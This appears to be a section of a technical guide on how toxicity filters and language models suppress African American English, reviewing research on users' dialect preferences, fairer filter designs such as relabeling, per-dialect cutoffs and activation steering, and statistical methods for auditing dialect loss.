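Most of the effects are small, but those for AAE speakers consistently favor an agent that uses SAE. The researchers had expected people to prefer an agent that spoke like them.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons. Some found the SAE agent clearer or more professional. Others thought the AAE agent sounded fake, and one disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. One of Basoah and colleagues' interviewees also called ChatGPT's attempt to continue her story "almost disrespectful" and compared it to movies from the 1970s. Other interviewees wanted tools to support AAE, so people object partly to bad imitation and partly to a machine using AAE at all.

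In the experiment, an agent answered factual questions in its own voice. Nobody had requested AAE, and GPT-4 had translated the agent's lines from stock phrases, although other participants had checked that they read as AAE. The results are a good reason not to make a chatbot adopt AAE just because the user writes in it. They are much less relevant to a story, song or text message that the user wants in their own voice.

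One AAE speaker in the experiment wrote that the SAE agent sounded intelligent and that the AAE agent didn't know how to speak "proper English". Landlords and jurors make the same judgment, but here it came from a speaker of the variety, much as Lambert's French-speaking listeners favored English. A developer who overrode such preferences on the grounds that they are a product of prejudice would be deciding for Black users how a machine should address them, which is hard to justify as respect for those users.

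Standard English also has practical value. Interview participants used writing tools to sound more professional in emails to colleagues and thought the tools could help people get past automated screening of job applications. One described Grammarly's effect as sounding "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", and added that she did not consider the two the same. Another said her immigrant parents used suggested corrections when dictating messages to business vendors.

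The evidence on prejudice supports these users. A landlord may reject a caller for how they sound, and a model that ranks applicants may rate the AAE version of a text as less intelligent, so an AAE speaker has good reason to want SAE in a cover letter. If a chatbot kept the AAE anyway, they could lose an interview. Even without a request, SAE is a sensible default for formal documents, since most of Sandoval and colleagues' participants seemed to want it there.

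Writing in SAE gives only limited protection from prejudice. If Flores and Rosa are right, a reader who knows the applicant is Black may still find fault with the standard version. Using SAE also leaves the prejudice in place and puts the work of avoiding it on the people it harms. An applicant who needs a job soon may still want to use it.

These reasons for using SAE depend on the reader and the purpose, which the user usually knows best. A filter like GeDi applies the same classifier to a cover letter and a message to a cousin, although only the cover letter goes to a stranger who might hold the dialect against the writer.

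## How to build a filter that spares dialect

Developers can protect African American English (AAE) at each step from labeling a classifier's training data to showing a reply to the user. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that judge existing posts, so it can show that scores became fairer, but not that a model then wrote more AAE.

### Labels from people who know the variety

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used only African American raters fluent in AAE to label the emotions in tweets with many AAE features. The popular emotion classifier SpanEmo detected anger in 60 percent of the tweets in which these raters saw none, compared with 25 percent for general American English. Raters who misread AAE as the classifier did would have hidden this error. The same could happen with toxicity, which also depends on tone.

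Hiring raters by race doesn't guarantee more lenient labels. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group of other Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments. The African American raters and the control group did not differ detectably in how often they called a comment toxic. African American raters were slightly less likely to see an insult but more likely to see a threat (the control group's odds were 0.71 times theirs). Following their judgment could therefore make a filter stricter about threats. The study is weak evidence about AAE because the researchers chose most of the comments for mentioning Black or LGBTQ people and did not check whether the raters spoke AAE.

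Developers can also show raters a text's likely dialect, which made raters more lenient in Sap and colleagues' experiment. They can keep every rating instead of only the majority view. In Goyal and colleagues' data, each comment has five ratings from each of three groups. If all five African American raters call a comment harmless and eight of the other ten raters call it toxic, a majority vote labels it toxic by eight to seven. With separate ratings, a developer can train a classifier on each group's judgments and decide which to follow for a given use. This doesn't help when the group itself is split, as the *IYKYK* annotators were over reclaimed slurs.

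### Retraining the classifier

Relabeling and collecting new data are expensive, so researchers have tried to train fair classifiers on biased labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods on the 2018 collection of abusive tweets. One trains the main classifier alongside a simple model that receives only the tweet's estimated dialect. Because the simple model already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, training pushes the main classifier less toward learning it. The developer discards the simple model after training. Another method trains only on the third of the tweets that are hardest to classify, since the easy ones often contain an obvious cue such as a swear word.

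They also tried correcting the labels. GPT-3 translated AAE tweets with toxic labels into standard English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, the researchers relabeled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84 percent.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets flagged, African American authors | All tweets flagged, white authors |
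|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best, even with a crude translator, but the classifier still flagged African American authors about one and a half times as often as white authors. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE but slightly increased the ratio between the rates at which the two groups were flagged. The first column probably misses part of the problem, because it covers only tweets that the original raters called harmless. If they wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet toxic, the classifier is counted as correct when it flags that tweet.

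In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, written in 2020), Iftimie and Zinn also found that the success of debiasing depended heavily on how they built the training data.

More recent evidence favors adding dialect examples to the training data. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that check requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts from Standard American English (SAE) into AAE and four other varieties, then trained a small classifier on different mixtures. When they trained it only on SAE, its false positive rate on the other varieties differed from its rate on SAE by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap. Even a training set with 1 percent dialect prompts (roughly 40) reduced it to about 0.1 points.

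That result is probably too optimistic for chatbots. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky image requests and the harmless ones from photo captions, so they were easy to tell apart in any dialect. No native speakers checked the translations. A filter for conversation has to separate friendly swearing from abuse, and 40 examples are unlikely to teach it the difference.

### A cutoff for each variety

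If a classifier scores AAE too high, a developer can raise the cutoff for AAE without changing the classifier. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes this method for systems that verify people by their voices. Separate cutoffs can reduce wrongful rejections in groups that a shared cutoff penalizes, without letting in more impostors.

Suppose a toxicity filter checks 1,000 AAE texts and 1,000 SAE texts, and 100 of each are abusive (all figures are invented). With a cutoff of 0.70 for both dialects, it flags 180 harmless AAE texts and 50 harmless SAE texts. Raising the AAE cutoff to 0.85 cuts the number of harmless AAE texts flagged to 50, but the filter now misses 25 abusive AAE texts instead of 10.

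The filter also needs a dialect detector to choose the cutoff. Suppose the detector recognizes 80 percent of AAE texts and mistakes 10 percent of SAE texts for AAE, with the same rates for abusive and harmless texts. The filter still applies the lower cutoff to the AAE texts the detector misses, so it wrongly flags 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 180, or 76, harmless AAE texts. It applies the higher cutoff to the SAE texts mistaken for AAE. If it applied that cutoff to all SAE texts, it would flag only 10 of the 900 harmless ones but miss 40 of the 100 abusive ones.

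| | Harmless AAE flagged | Abusive AAE missed | Harmless SAE flagged | Abusive SAE missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 180 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Two cutoffs, perfect detector | 50 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Two cutoffs, imperfect detector | 76 | 22 | 46 | 22 |

Even with the imperfect detector, the filter lets through 104 more harmless AAE texts, but also 12 more abusive AAE texts and 2 more abusive SAE texts. An abuser could also get the higher cutoff by adding a few AAE words to an insult.

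Real detectors may well be worse than this one. Deas and colleagues' readers found AAE features in fewer than half of the documents that a widely used detector had classed as AAE. Requiring a higher probability that a text is AAE leaves little text for setting the cutoff. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), a minimum probability of 0.8 left between 7 and 74 AAE texts in each of four datasets. *How AI Fails* (2025) avoids the shortage by taking 10,000 high-confidence examples of each variety from a collection of millions of tweets. Such a sample leaves out text that mixes AAE and SAE, where a detector probably makes most of its mistakes.

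A separate cutoff also fails if harmless and toxic texts get the same extreme scores. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, looked for the best cutoff for each of several groups mentioned in comments. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 points higher than for comments mentioning no group, and a separate cutoff reduced the difference only to 19.7. For comments mentioning Muslims, the difference grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. The experiment tested mentions of groups, so it doesn't show how well separate cutoffs would work for dialects.

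*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects in principle to equalizing false positive rates between groups, because when abuse is rarer in one group, doing so requires different cutoffs, whatever the groups' interests. The objection is weaker when the scores themselves are wrong. A developer could choose the AAE cutoff so that text scoring at that cutoff is as likely to be abusive as text scoring at the SAE cutoff, without forcing the false positive rates to be equal.

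### Scoring a standard paraphrase

A filter could also translate each AAE draft into SAE, score the translation, and deliver the original if the translation passes. Zhou and colleagues tested translation only as a way to correct training labels. They strongly cautioned against using their method in real applications, partly because GPT-3, which produced the translations, was probably trained on few varieties of AAE.

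Translation has improved since then. Kim and colleagues used a second model to translate their dialect prompts back into SAE, and the toxicity scores barely changed. But the prompts were originally in SAE, so they probably contained little in-group language, which is the hardest part to translate.

Having a filter score a GPT-3 rewrite instead of the original text can keep it from penalizing harmless swearing, but it can also hide slurs. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which has the same meaning without the swear word. In another, a tweet saying that someone "needs anger management", GPT-3 replaced the n-word ending in *-a* with "guy". The original could be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it, but the filter would let it through either way because the rewrite contains no slur.

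A safer version would translate only the grammar and leave slurs, swear words and threats unchanged. This would protect habitual *be* and double negatives, and a separate check would handle the in-group words. Both versions need a finished sentence to translate, so they work better in a filter that checks drafts than in one that reweights every word.

### A lighter touch during decoding

Suppose a reweighting filter like GeDi estimates a 0.70 probability that the text is nontoxic if the next word is *finna*, and 0.05 if the next word completes a threat. At a filter strength of ω = 2, *finna* keeps 49 percent of its weight and the threatening word keeps 0.25 percent. At ω = 10, *finna* keeps less than 3 percent. The weaker filter already removes nearly all of the threatening word's weight, so the extra strength mainly removes harmless language. But if the classifier gave both words the same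 probability, changing ω could not suppress one more than the other.

Xu and colleagues found that the perplexity gap between African American English (AAE) and standard English grew as they increased the strength of detoxification, which supports using a weaker filter. *DESTEIN* (2024) reports that many decoding methods make text unusable beyond a critical strength. Its own method, which alters the model's hidden states, reduced the average toxicity score to 0.030 before fluency collapsed. However, a model could lose the ability to write AAE well before that point, and a fluency measure would miss the loss if the model still wrote fluent standard English.

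A filter could instead act only on very high toxicity scores. This would spare African American English that gets middling scores, but Welbl and colleagues point out that a higher score means the classifier is more certain, not that the text is worse. In Sap and colleagues' test, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.9 would still have blocked it.

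Some debiasing methods make a classifier's highest scores less trustworthy. Surana trained one classifier normally and two with methods that give more weight to rare groups or to the groups with the most errors. The ordinary classifier scored no harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay people above 0.99, while the other two scored 1.5 to 4.3 percent of them above that level. For example, the score for "His skin is white like the Clintons" rose from 0.91 to 0.99. Each percentage represents only a handful of comments, but the change is reason enough to check the top scores again after retraining.

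Sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model has a similar weakness. When Surana set aside the 30 percent of comments that the ordinary classifier was least sure about, the error rate on the rest fell from 5.4 to 0.8 percent. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14 percent or more no matter how many Surana set aside, because the classifier was often wrong with high confidence.

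When a filter acts, the application can ask the model for a rewrite that keeps the user's dialect. In an app that bans swearing, "She be working all damn day" would become "She be working all day". The application would tell the model to remove "damn" and leave the grammar alone, then compare the AAE features in the two versions. This could fail if the model writes poor AAE, or if the filter flags every new version because of the dialect itself.

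### Steering the model toward AAE

Fixing the filter doesn't help if the model rarely writes AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests a remedy called activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it writes but leaves its trained parameters alone. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through a model. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state for SAE from the one for AAE. The average difference gives a "dialect direction", v, at each layer of the model.
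2. They scrambled the model's representation of AAE features, then restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time. The four layers where this moved the model most toward AAE became the ones to steer.
3. As the model writes, the software adds a small step in the dialect direction at those four layers.

new hidden state = old hidden state + β × w × v

Here β sets the overall strength, and w gives more weight to the layers that mattered most in step 2.

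The researchers compared steering with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on matching continuations, and with a prompt containing four worked examples. The table gives the dialect match rate for AAE, the share of cases in which a model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening:

| Model | Unchanged | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
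| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points, clearly more than the alternatives, but the models still chose SAE in a third to a half of cases. A prompt with an instruction instead of examples raised the rate by only 2 to 6 points. That comparison is less fair, because the instruction was to disregard dialect and judge by meaning. A direct request to keep the user's dialect might work better.

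The side effects on SAE were mostly small. When given SAE openings, the models' rate of choosing SAE endings changed by less than 3 points. Perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5 percent for five models, but by 19 percent for Phi-3. Too much steering does more damage. At the highest steering strength, Phi-4's match rate for SAE fell from 89 to 68 percent.

Three AAE speakers on the research team then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. The steered version matched the dialect better in 73.0 percent of their judgments and the unsteered version in 9.8 percent. The speakers found exaggerated AAE in 5.1 percent of the steered texts and 35.2 percent of the unsteered ones. Surprisingly, steering toward AAE made the dialect less exaggerated, and the study doesn't explain why. Raters from outside the team would make these results more convincing.

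The researchers left out posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms and did not add a toxicity filter, which could undo much of the gain from steering. If steering raised the starting probability of *finna* from 0.60 to 0.80 in the earlier GeDi example, a gain similar to those in the experiments, its final share at ω = 10 would rise only from 7 to 16 percent. Steering might also trigger the filter, because the dialect direction was computed from tweets and tidier translations and so may push the model toward swearing and casual spelling as well.

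### Letting users choose

Letting users choose the variety of English would avoid some of the guesswork. Many participants in Sandoval and colleagues' survey wanted a switch they could control. The setting could offer SAE, AAE or the variety of the user's own text, and users could change it for each task. It could also determine the filter's cutoff, so the filter would not need a dialect detector.

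The setting that allows swearing and reclaimed slurs should be separate from the one for dialect. Some AAE speakers never swear, and they shouldn't have to accept slurs to get habitual *be*. Queer users may want reclaimed words in otherwise standard English. The app should ask about language rather than race or sexuality, and keep the answer no longer than necessary, because even a language preference can reveal something private.

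Settings can fail if people don't find them or forget to change them, and an abuser can switch them on. A guard might also become stricter when a text is labeled as AAE, since dialect labels produced bias in Kondapally and colleagues' tests that remained pronounced even after retraining.

### Abuse aimed at the same speakers

A looser filter may let through abuse aimed at the people it is meant to help. In the constructed example, separate cutoffs more than doubled the number of abusive AAE texts that the filter missed. Some of those texts could be threats from one AAE speaker to another, or a racist's mocking imitation of AAE. A steered model might also write such imitations more convincingly. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that developers consider a fix for false positives unfinished until they have measured how it affects the same community's protection from abuse.

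Some filters already protect AAE speakers less than SAE speakers. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's Moderation API detected 30.0 percent of harmful prompts in SAE but 26.9 percent of the same prompts in AAE. By contrast, the open classifier NSFW-T flagged 15.6 percent of harmless SAE prompts and 32.4 percent of harmless AAE ones. A higher cutoff for AAE might reduce the number of harmless prompts NSFW-T flags, but it would make the Moderation API miss even more harmful ones. NSFW-T also flagged harmless Jamaican English prompts less often than SAE ones, so a correction for AAE can't simply be applied to every dialect.

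Changing a cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing another, while a better classifier can reduce both, as the larger Qwen3Guard did in Sabadin and colleagues' English tests. Separating types of harm also helps, because a developer can then relax the rules on swearing in a private story while staying strict about threats and about insults aimed at a real person. This would spare much of the harmless language, though it wouldn't settle every case involving a slur.

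### Which measures work together

Better labels and more real AAE in the classifier's training data should come first, because they would improve every filter that relies on the classifier. Rewriting text only after the classifier flags it works well with these changes, since fairer scores mean fewer flags and rewriting limits the damage from those that remain. A user's choice of language variety can guide both the rewriting and any steering.

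If retraining fixes the scores for AAE, an earlier, higher cutoff for AAE becomes too lenient, so the developer has to reset it. The same applies to a rule that acts only on high scores. Steering is worth adding when the unfiltered model loses the dialect, but probably not to counteract a biased filter.

Steering is the only one of these measures with direct evidence that it made a model write more recognizable AAE, and that test used no toxicity filter. Xu and colleagues tested lower filter strength mainly by measuring perplexity on existing tweets. The evidence for better labels, retraining and separate cutoffs comes from classification. Dialect-preserving rewrites and paraphrase scoring have not been tested as ways to keep AAE in a model's filtered output.

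## How to audit a filter for dialect loss

To separate a safety filter's effect on African American English (AAE) from the model's own preference for Standard American English (SAE), auditors need the same model's replies to prompts in both dialects, with the filter on and with it off.

### Prompts that differ only in dialect

The two versions of a prompt should have the same content, formality and swearing. "She be working all damn day" pairs well with "She usually works all damn day", but not with "She works long hours".

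The paired tweets in one widely used collection differ in more than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined the AAE tweets and SAE versions that Hofmann and colleagues had used to measure stereotypes. The online workers who wrote the SAE versions were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which makes a text more formal as well as more standard. They were also instructed to keep every swear word except the n-word, but many dropped others anyway. When Harvey and colleagues searched for ten common swear words, the AAE tweet contained more of them than its SAE version in over 10 percent of pairs.

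A toxicity filter would treat such pairs differently even if it had no bias against AAE. Xu and colleagues used the same source, so swearing may explain part of the AAE gap they found.

People who speak the dialect write the best test prompts. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in math, logic, coding and planning. The speakers edited each other's versions to make them sound natural, and people who don't speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information. The researchers used GPT-4o to flag remaining errors, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. Almost every model solved fewer problems in AAE than in the original wording, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent.

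Writers should start some pairs in AAE, because someone who starts from an SAE sentence may never think of an expression that has no SAE equivalent. People may also shift toward standard English with a stranger, so *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. For the same reason, people asked to type AAE into a form for a company they don't know may use less of it than they do with friends.

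The prompts should include plain text, friendly swearing, reclaimed slurs and real abuse, and auditors should report the results for each kind separately. In some tasks, such as continuing a text message, the user should clearly want output in the prompt's dialect.

### Why synthetic dialect understates the effect

A cheaper option is a program that inserts AAE features into SAE text. Lin and colleagues tried this with their own problems. The more features they inserted, the worse the models generally did, but even the heaviest version lowered their performance less than the speakers' rewrites did. The speakers had changed more than grammar, for example turning "encode the answer" into "wrap it up". The words that best distinguished the speakers' versions, such as *up* and *gotta*, were also somewhat more closely related to GPT-4o's drops in performance than the textbook features were.

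Synthetic AAE probably understates the effect of a toxicity filter even more, because these filters react mainly to words. Multi-VALUE, the program that Harvey and colleagues recommend when auditors can't recruit speakers, changes grammar and some spellings but not vocabulary, so its output would contain little of the slang that sets off a filter.

Synthetic text can also overstate a penalty. Mire and colleagues' conversions were garbled, which probably inflated the penalty they measured in reward models. Harvey and colleagues warn against using language models to write the dialect, because the models exaggerate its features. So auditors can't assume that the real penalty is at least as large as the one measured on synthetic text.

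Small artificial edits are still useful for finding a cause. Harvey and colleagues asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, questions such as "This jacket machine washable?" It answered incorrectly 25 of 36 times when *is* was missing and 6 of 108 times when it was included. Haq and Saldías defend minimal edits by arguing that free rewriting can make a prompt easier or harder for reasons unrelated to dialect. An audit can use speakers' prompts for its main result and single-feature edits to help explain it.

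### Running the model with and without the filter

Auditors should keep everything except the filter the same, including the model version, the instructions and the sampling settings. If the filter checks finished drafts, they can save the unfiltered drafts and run the filter on them afterward, so both conditions start from identical text. A reweighting filter changes words as the model writes, so the model has to write each reply twice, once with the filter and once without, and the two replies will differ partly by chance. Auditors can measure that chance variation by running the unfiltered model twice.

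*Not Safe for All* compares image generators with and without safeguards. Without safeguards, the dialect of the prompt made little difference. A safeguard called PromptGuard censored harmless dialect prompts much more than harmless SAE ones, while another, SLD, did not. With PromptGuard, then, most of the loss came from the safeguard. Text models may give a different result, because many of them favor SAE even without a filter.

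Outsiders usually can't switch off a commercial chatbot's filter. Harvey and colleagues suggest building a copy from the same underlying model and instructions, then changing one component at a time. They tried this with Amazon's chatbot Rufus, using a different underlying model because Amazon's is private. On more than 90 percent of prompts, the copy and the original agreed on whether to express uncertainty, for instance by asking for clarification. But the researchers advise against judging a copy on anything that its missing safeguards would affect, so a copy is little use for auditing a secret filter. Comparing a commercial chatbot's output with the filter on and off therefore requires the company's cooperation.

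### What to count

The main measure is the dialect match rate, the share of replies in the same variety as the prompt. Counting grammatical features is an unreliable way to measure it, because people who speak AAE don't use a distinctive feature in every sentence. In the interview study, three model setups each continued 100 conversations 50 times. A detector found at least one of five AAE features in only 14 percent of the real speakers' next turns, and in 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns. An auditor who expected a feature in every reply would classify most of the human turns as SAE. The human figure is rough because it comes from only 100 turns, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent.

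The AAE was also unevenly spread. One setup produced it in only 37 of the 100 conversations, and usually in just a few of the 50 attempts at each. Fifty replies to one prompt are therefore much less informative than one reply to each of 50 prompts.

Errors by automatic detectors also make the measured loss smaller than the true loss. Suppose a filter cuts the share of AAE replies from 50 to 33 percent, and the detector recognizes 70 percent of AAE replies and mistakes 5 percent of the others for AAE. The measured share would fall from 37.5 to about 26.5 percent, a loss of 11 points instead of 17.

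AAE speakers are better judges, as long as they don't know which replies went through the filter. They can also rate whether a reply makes sense, how formal it is and whether it sounds like mockery, since leaving a caricature in place shouldn't count in a filter's favor. Auditors should also compare the lengths of the replies. In the interview study, the linguist who compared pairs of continuations chose the longer one in 72 percent of the decisions that weren't ties, so a filter could lower ratings just by shortening replies.

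Refusals can be explicit, but they also include evasive answers, blocked replies and replies that stop partway. Haq and Saldías read 250 responses before choosing the phrases for their automatic search, which let them include evasions such as "provide the full prompt". A manual check of 504 responses found no false alarms and only two or three missed refusals. If the system discards drafts until one passes, auditors should also count the discarded drafts, because users never see them.

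Finally, auditors need both harmless and abusive texts in each variety to measure false positives and misses. Reporting only false positives can be misleading. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list on Hindi written in Latin script. It flagged no harmless sentences, but it also missed every hateful sentence without slurs or open insults, because the list's Hindi words were in a different script.

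### Isolating the filter's effect

Because a filter may also damage SAE replies, the dialect penalty is only the loss on AAE prompts beyond the loss on SAE prompts:

extra AAE loss = (AAE match rate off − AAE match rate on) − (SAE match rate off − SAE match rate on)

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It cancels out the model's own preference for SAE, which is present whether the filter is on or off, and any damage the filter does equally to both varieties.

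Suppose auditors have 400 matched pairs of harmless prompts, each asking the model to continue a story in the same voice. AAE speakers sort the replies into three groups (all the figures are invented):

| Prompts and filter | Same variety | Other variety | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, off | 200 (50%) | 188 (47%) | 12 (3%) |
| AAE, on | 132 (33%) | 216 (54%) | 52 (13%) |
| SAE, off | 380 (95%) | 8 (2%) | 12 (3%) |
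| SAE, on | 360 (90%) | 8 (2%) | 32 (8%) |

With the filter on, the match rate is 57 points lower for AAE than for SAE, but 45 points of that gap exist with the filter off. Turning the filter on lowers the match rate by 17 points for AAE and 5 for SAE, so it adds 12 points to the gap.

The other columns show what makes up those 12 points. Replies in the other variety rise by 7 points for AAE and not at all for SAE, so 7 of the 12 points are substitution, the only part that is a push toward standard English. Unusable replies rise by 10 points for AAE and 5 for SAE, so the remaining 5 points are suppression, or text too broken to use.

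Some of these changes happen by chance. Suppose 80 AAE prompts lost their matching reply when the filter came on and 12 gained one. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test for this kind of comparison. The test uses only the cases that changed, here 92. If the filter made no difference, those cases should split about evenly, and a split of 80 to 12 would be extremely unlikely. Suppose also that 26 SAE prompts lost a match and 6 gained one. If the changes in the two varieties are unrelated, the 95 percent interval for the extra AAE loss runs from about 7 to 17 points.

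The result in percentage points also depends on the model's match rate without the filter. If the unfiltered model had matched only 10 percent of AAE prompts, the filter could not have lowered the rate by more than 10 points. Auditors should therefore also report the match rate with the filter on as a percentage of the rate with it off. In the example, this is 66 percent for AAE (132 / 200) and 95 percent for SAE (360 / 380).

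Suppose the extra loss is 24 points in the 160 pairs with swearing and 4 points in the 240 pairs without it. The average is still 12, but 4 points from 240 pairs could easily be chance. The auditors could then conclude that this filter makes the model switch to SAE more often and that it penalizes swearing in AAE more than the same swearing in SAE, but not that it penalizes AAE grammar by itself.

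### Checking the translations

If a machine translated the prompts, a difference between the AAE and SAE results may come from a change in meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces a check for this. The check builds on a simpler measure, Dialect Group Invariance (DGI), which is the share of pairs for which a model gives the AAE and SAE versions the same label.

The researchers had Gemini translate its SAE versions of the tweets back into AAE. They calculated conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI) only from tweets for which the audited model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and AAE speakers found the back-translation natural.

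cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

If the SAE version lost something important, the back-translation would probably lack it too and get a different label from the original, so the pair would be excluded. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs pass both tests, and in 810 of those the SAE version gets the same label as the original. Then cDGI is 810 / 900, or 0.90, and the label changes in the other 90 pairs are more likely due to dialect than to translation.

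The study applied this to six models that labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Two of them show how differently the results can turn out:

| Model | DGI | cDGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The scores barely rose for any of the six. Between 82 and 95 percent of the disagreement remained, so bad translation explains little of it.

But cDGI can't distinguish dialect bias from general inconsistency. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1 gave two AAE versions of the same tweet the same label only about 53 percent of the time, hardly more often than it gave an AAE and an SAE version the same label. Most of Llama's low score probably comes from unstable labels. Gemma-3's labels matched about 97 percent of the time between AAE versions but only 85 percent of the time across dialects, which is much better evidence that dialect affects its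 labels. Auditors could measure general inconsistency directly by adding two SAE wordings of each text.

The check can also miss a lost swear word. If the translator removes *damn* from the SAE version and puts it back in the AAE version, the pair passes both tests even though only the AAE version contains the word.

Auditors could use cDGI for filters by replacing the sentiment labels with "flag" and "pass". But a filter that flags 3 percent of AAE texts and 1 percent of SAE texts would still get a high score, because it gives both versions the same verdict in at least 96 percent of pairs, even though it flags AAE texts three times as often. The audit should therefore also report how many pairs have only the AAE version flagged and how many have only the SAE version flagged.

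### How large a gap chance produces

An audit of several varieties will often report the gap between the best-served and the worst-served. Sabadin and colleagues, who propose making this gap a headline result, show that it is never a fair measure on its own. Some varieties get lucky samples and others unlucky ones, and the gap picks out the extremes. They simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10 percent in every variety and recorded the average gap in percentage points:

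| Cases per variety | 2 varieties | 5 varieties | 10 varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

With ten varieties and 100 cases each, the best and worst results differ by 9.2 points on average by chance, even when the filter treats all varieties equally.

The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval for such a figure, fails for the gap between the largest and smallest rates. It repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the gap each time. Because that gap can't be negative, the interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations. When the true gap was 10 points, a nominal 95 percent interval included it only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

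Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead:

1. Pool the outcomes from all the varieties.
2. Shuffle them and deal them back out, giving each variety as many cases as it had before.
3. Calculate the gap between the best and worst, and repeat this thousands of times.

The average of these gaps is the gap to expect under equal treatment, and the p-value is the share of them that are at least as large as the real gap. Among the eleven languages in their own tests, the guard model PolyGuard had a gap of 12.3 points in the share of harmless sentences it flagged. Equal treatment would have produced an average gap of 12.6 points, so the real gap is no evidence of unequal false positives.

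Prompts that share a template or an author are less informative than independent ones, so the test should shuffle them as a group. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 hateful sentences per language from about 20 templates. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as for independent sentences.

They calculate that about 200 cases per variety give an 80 percent chance of detecting that one variety has a 20 percent error rate when the others have 10 percent. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per variety. False positives and misses each need that many cases, so testing for 5-point differences in both across five varieties takes about 8,000 texts. These sizes apply to error rates. Comparing match rates with the filter on and off needs a separate calculation, because it subtracts one change from another.

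Suppose the filter in the invented audit also classifies 400 harmless and 400 abusive texts in each variety. It flags 15 percent of the harmless texts in AAE and 6 percent in SAE, and it misses 12 percent of the abusive texts in AAE and 10 percent in SAE. With 400 cases per variety, chance alone produces a gap of about 1.7 points. The 9-point gap in false positives is far larger than that, while the 2-point gap in misses is only slightly larger.

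### Why the filter can't grade itself

An audit can't detect a filter's false positives if it uses the filter's own classifier as the judge. If the classifier scores a harmless AAE sentence as toxic, the audit records the filter's decision as correct. Replacing the sentence with SAE then lowers the toxicity score, which makes the loss of dialect look like an improvement in safety.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity across a decade of research with Perspective API. Researchers used its scores to label data, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well because the test contained the same mistakes.

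A classifier with a different name from the filter isn't always independent of it. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. In the interview study, Gemini with reasoning detected AAE features best, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.73 for an older classifier, but the researchers used the older one because Gemini had written some of the text. In an audit, AAE speakers should make the final judgments, and an independent classifier can help them search large amounts of text.

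### Repeating older studies without Perspective

Perspective shuts down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool, and it said it would handle access requests only until February 2026. Researchers who already have access can still save scores until the end of the year.

Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw updated the model without giving users a fixed version to cite. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether models write toxic text, the number of openings labeled toxic fell by 49 percent. About 10,000 changed from toxic to nontoxic, and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark.

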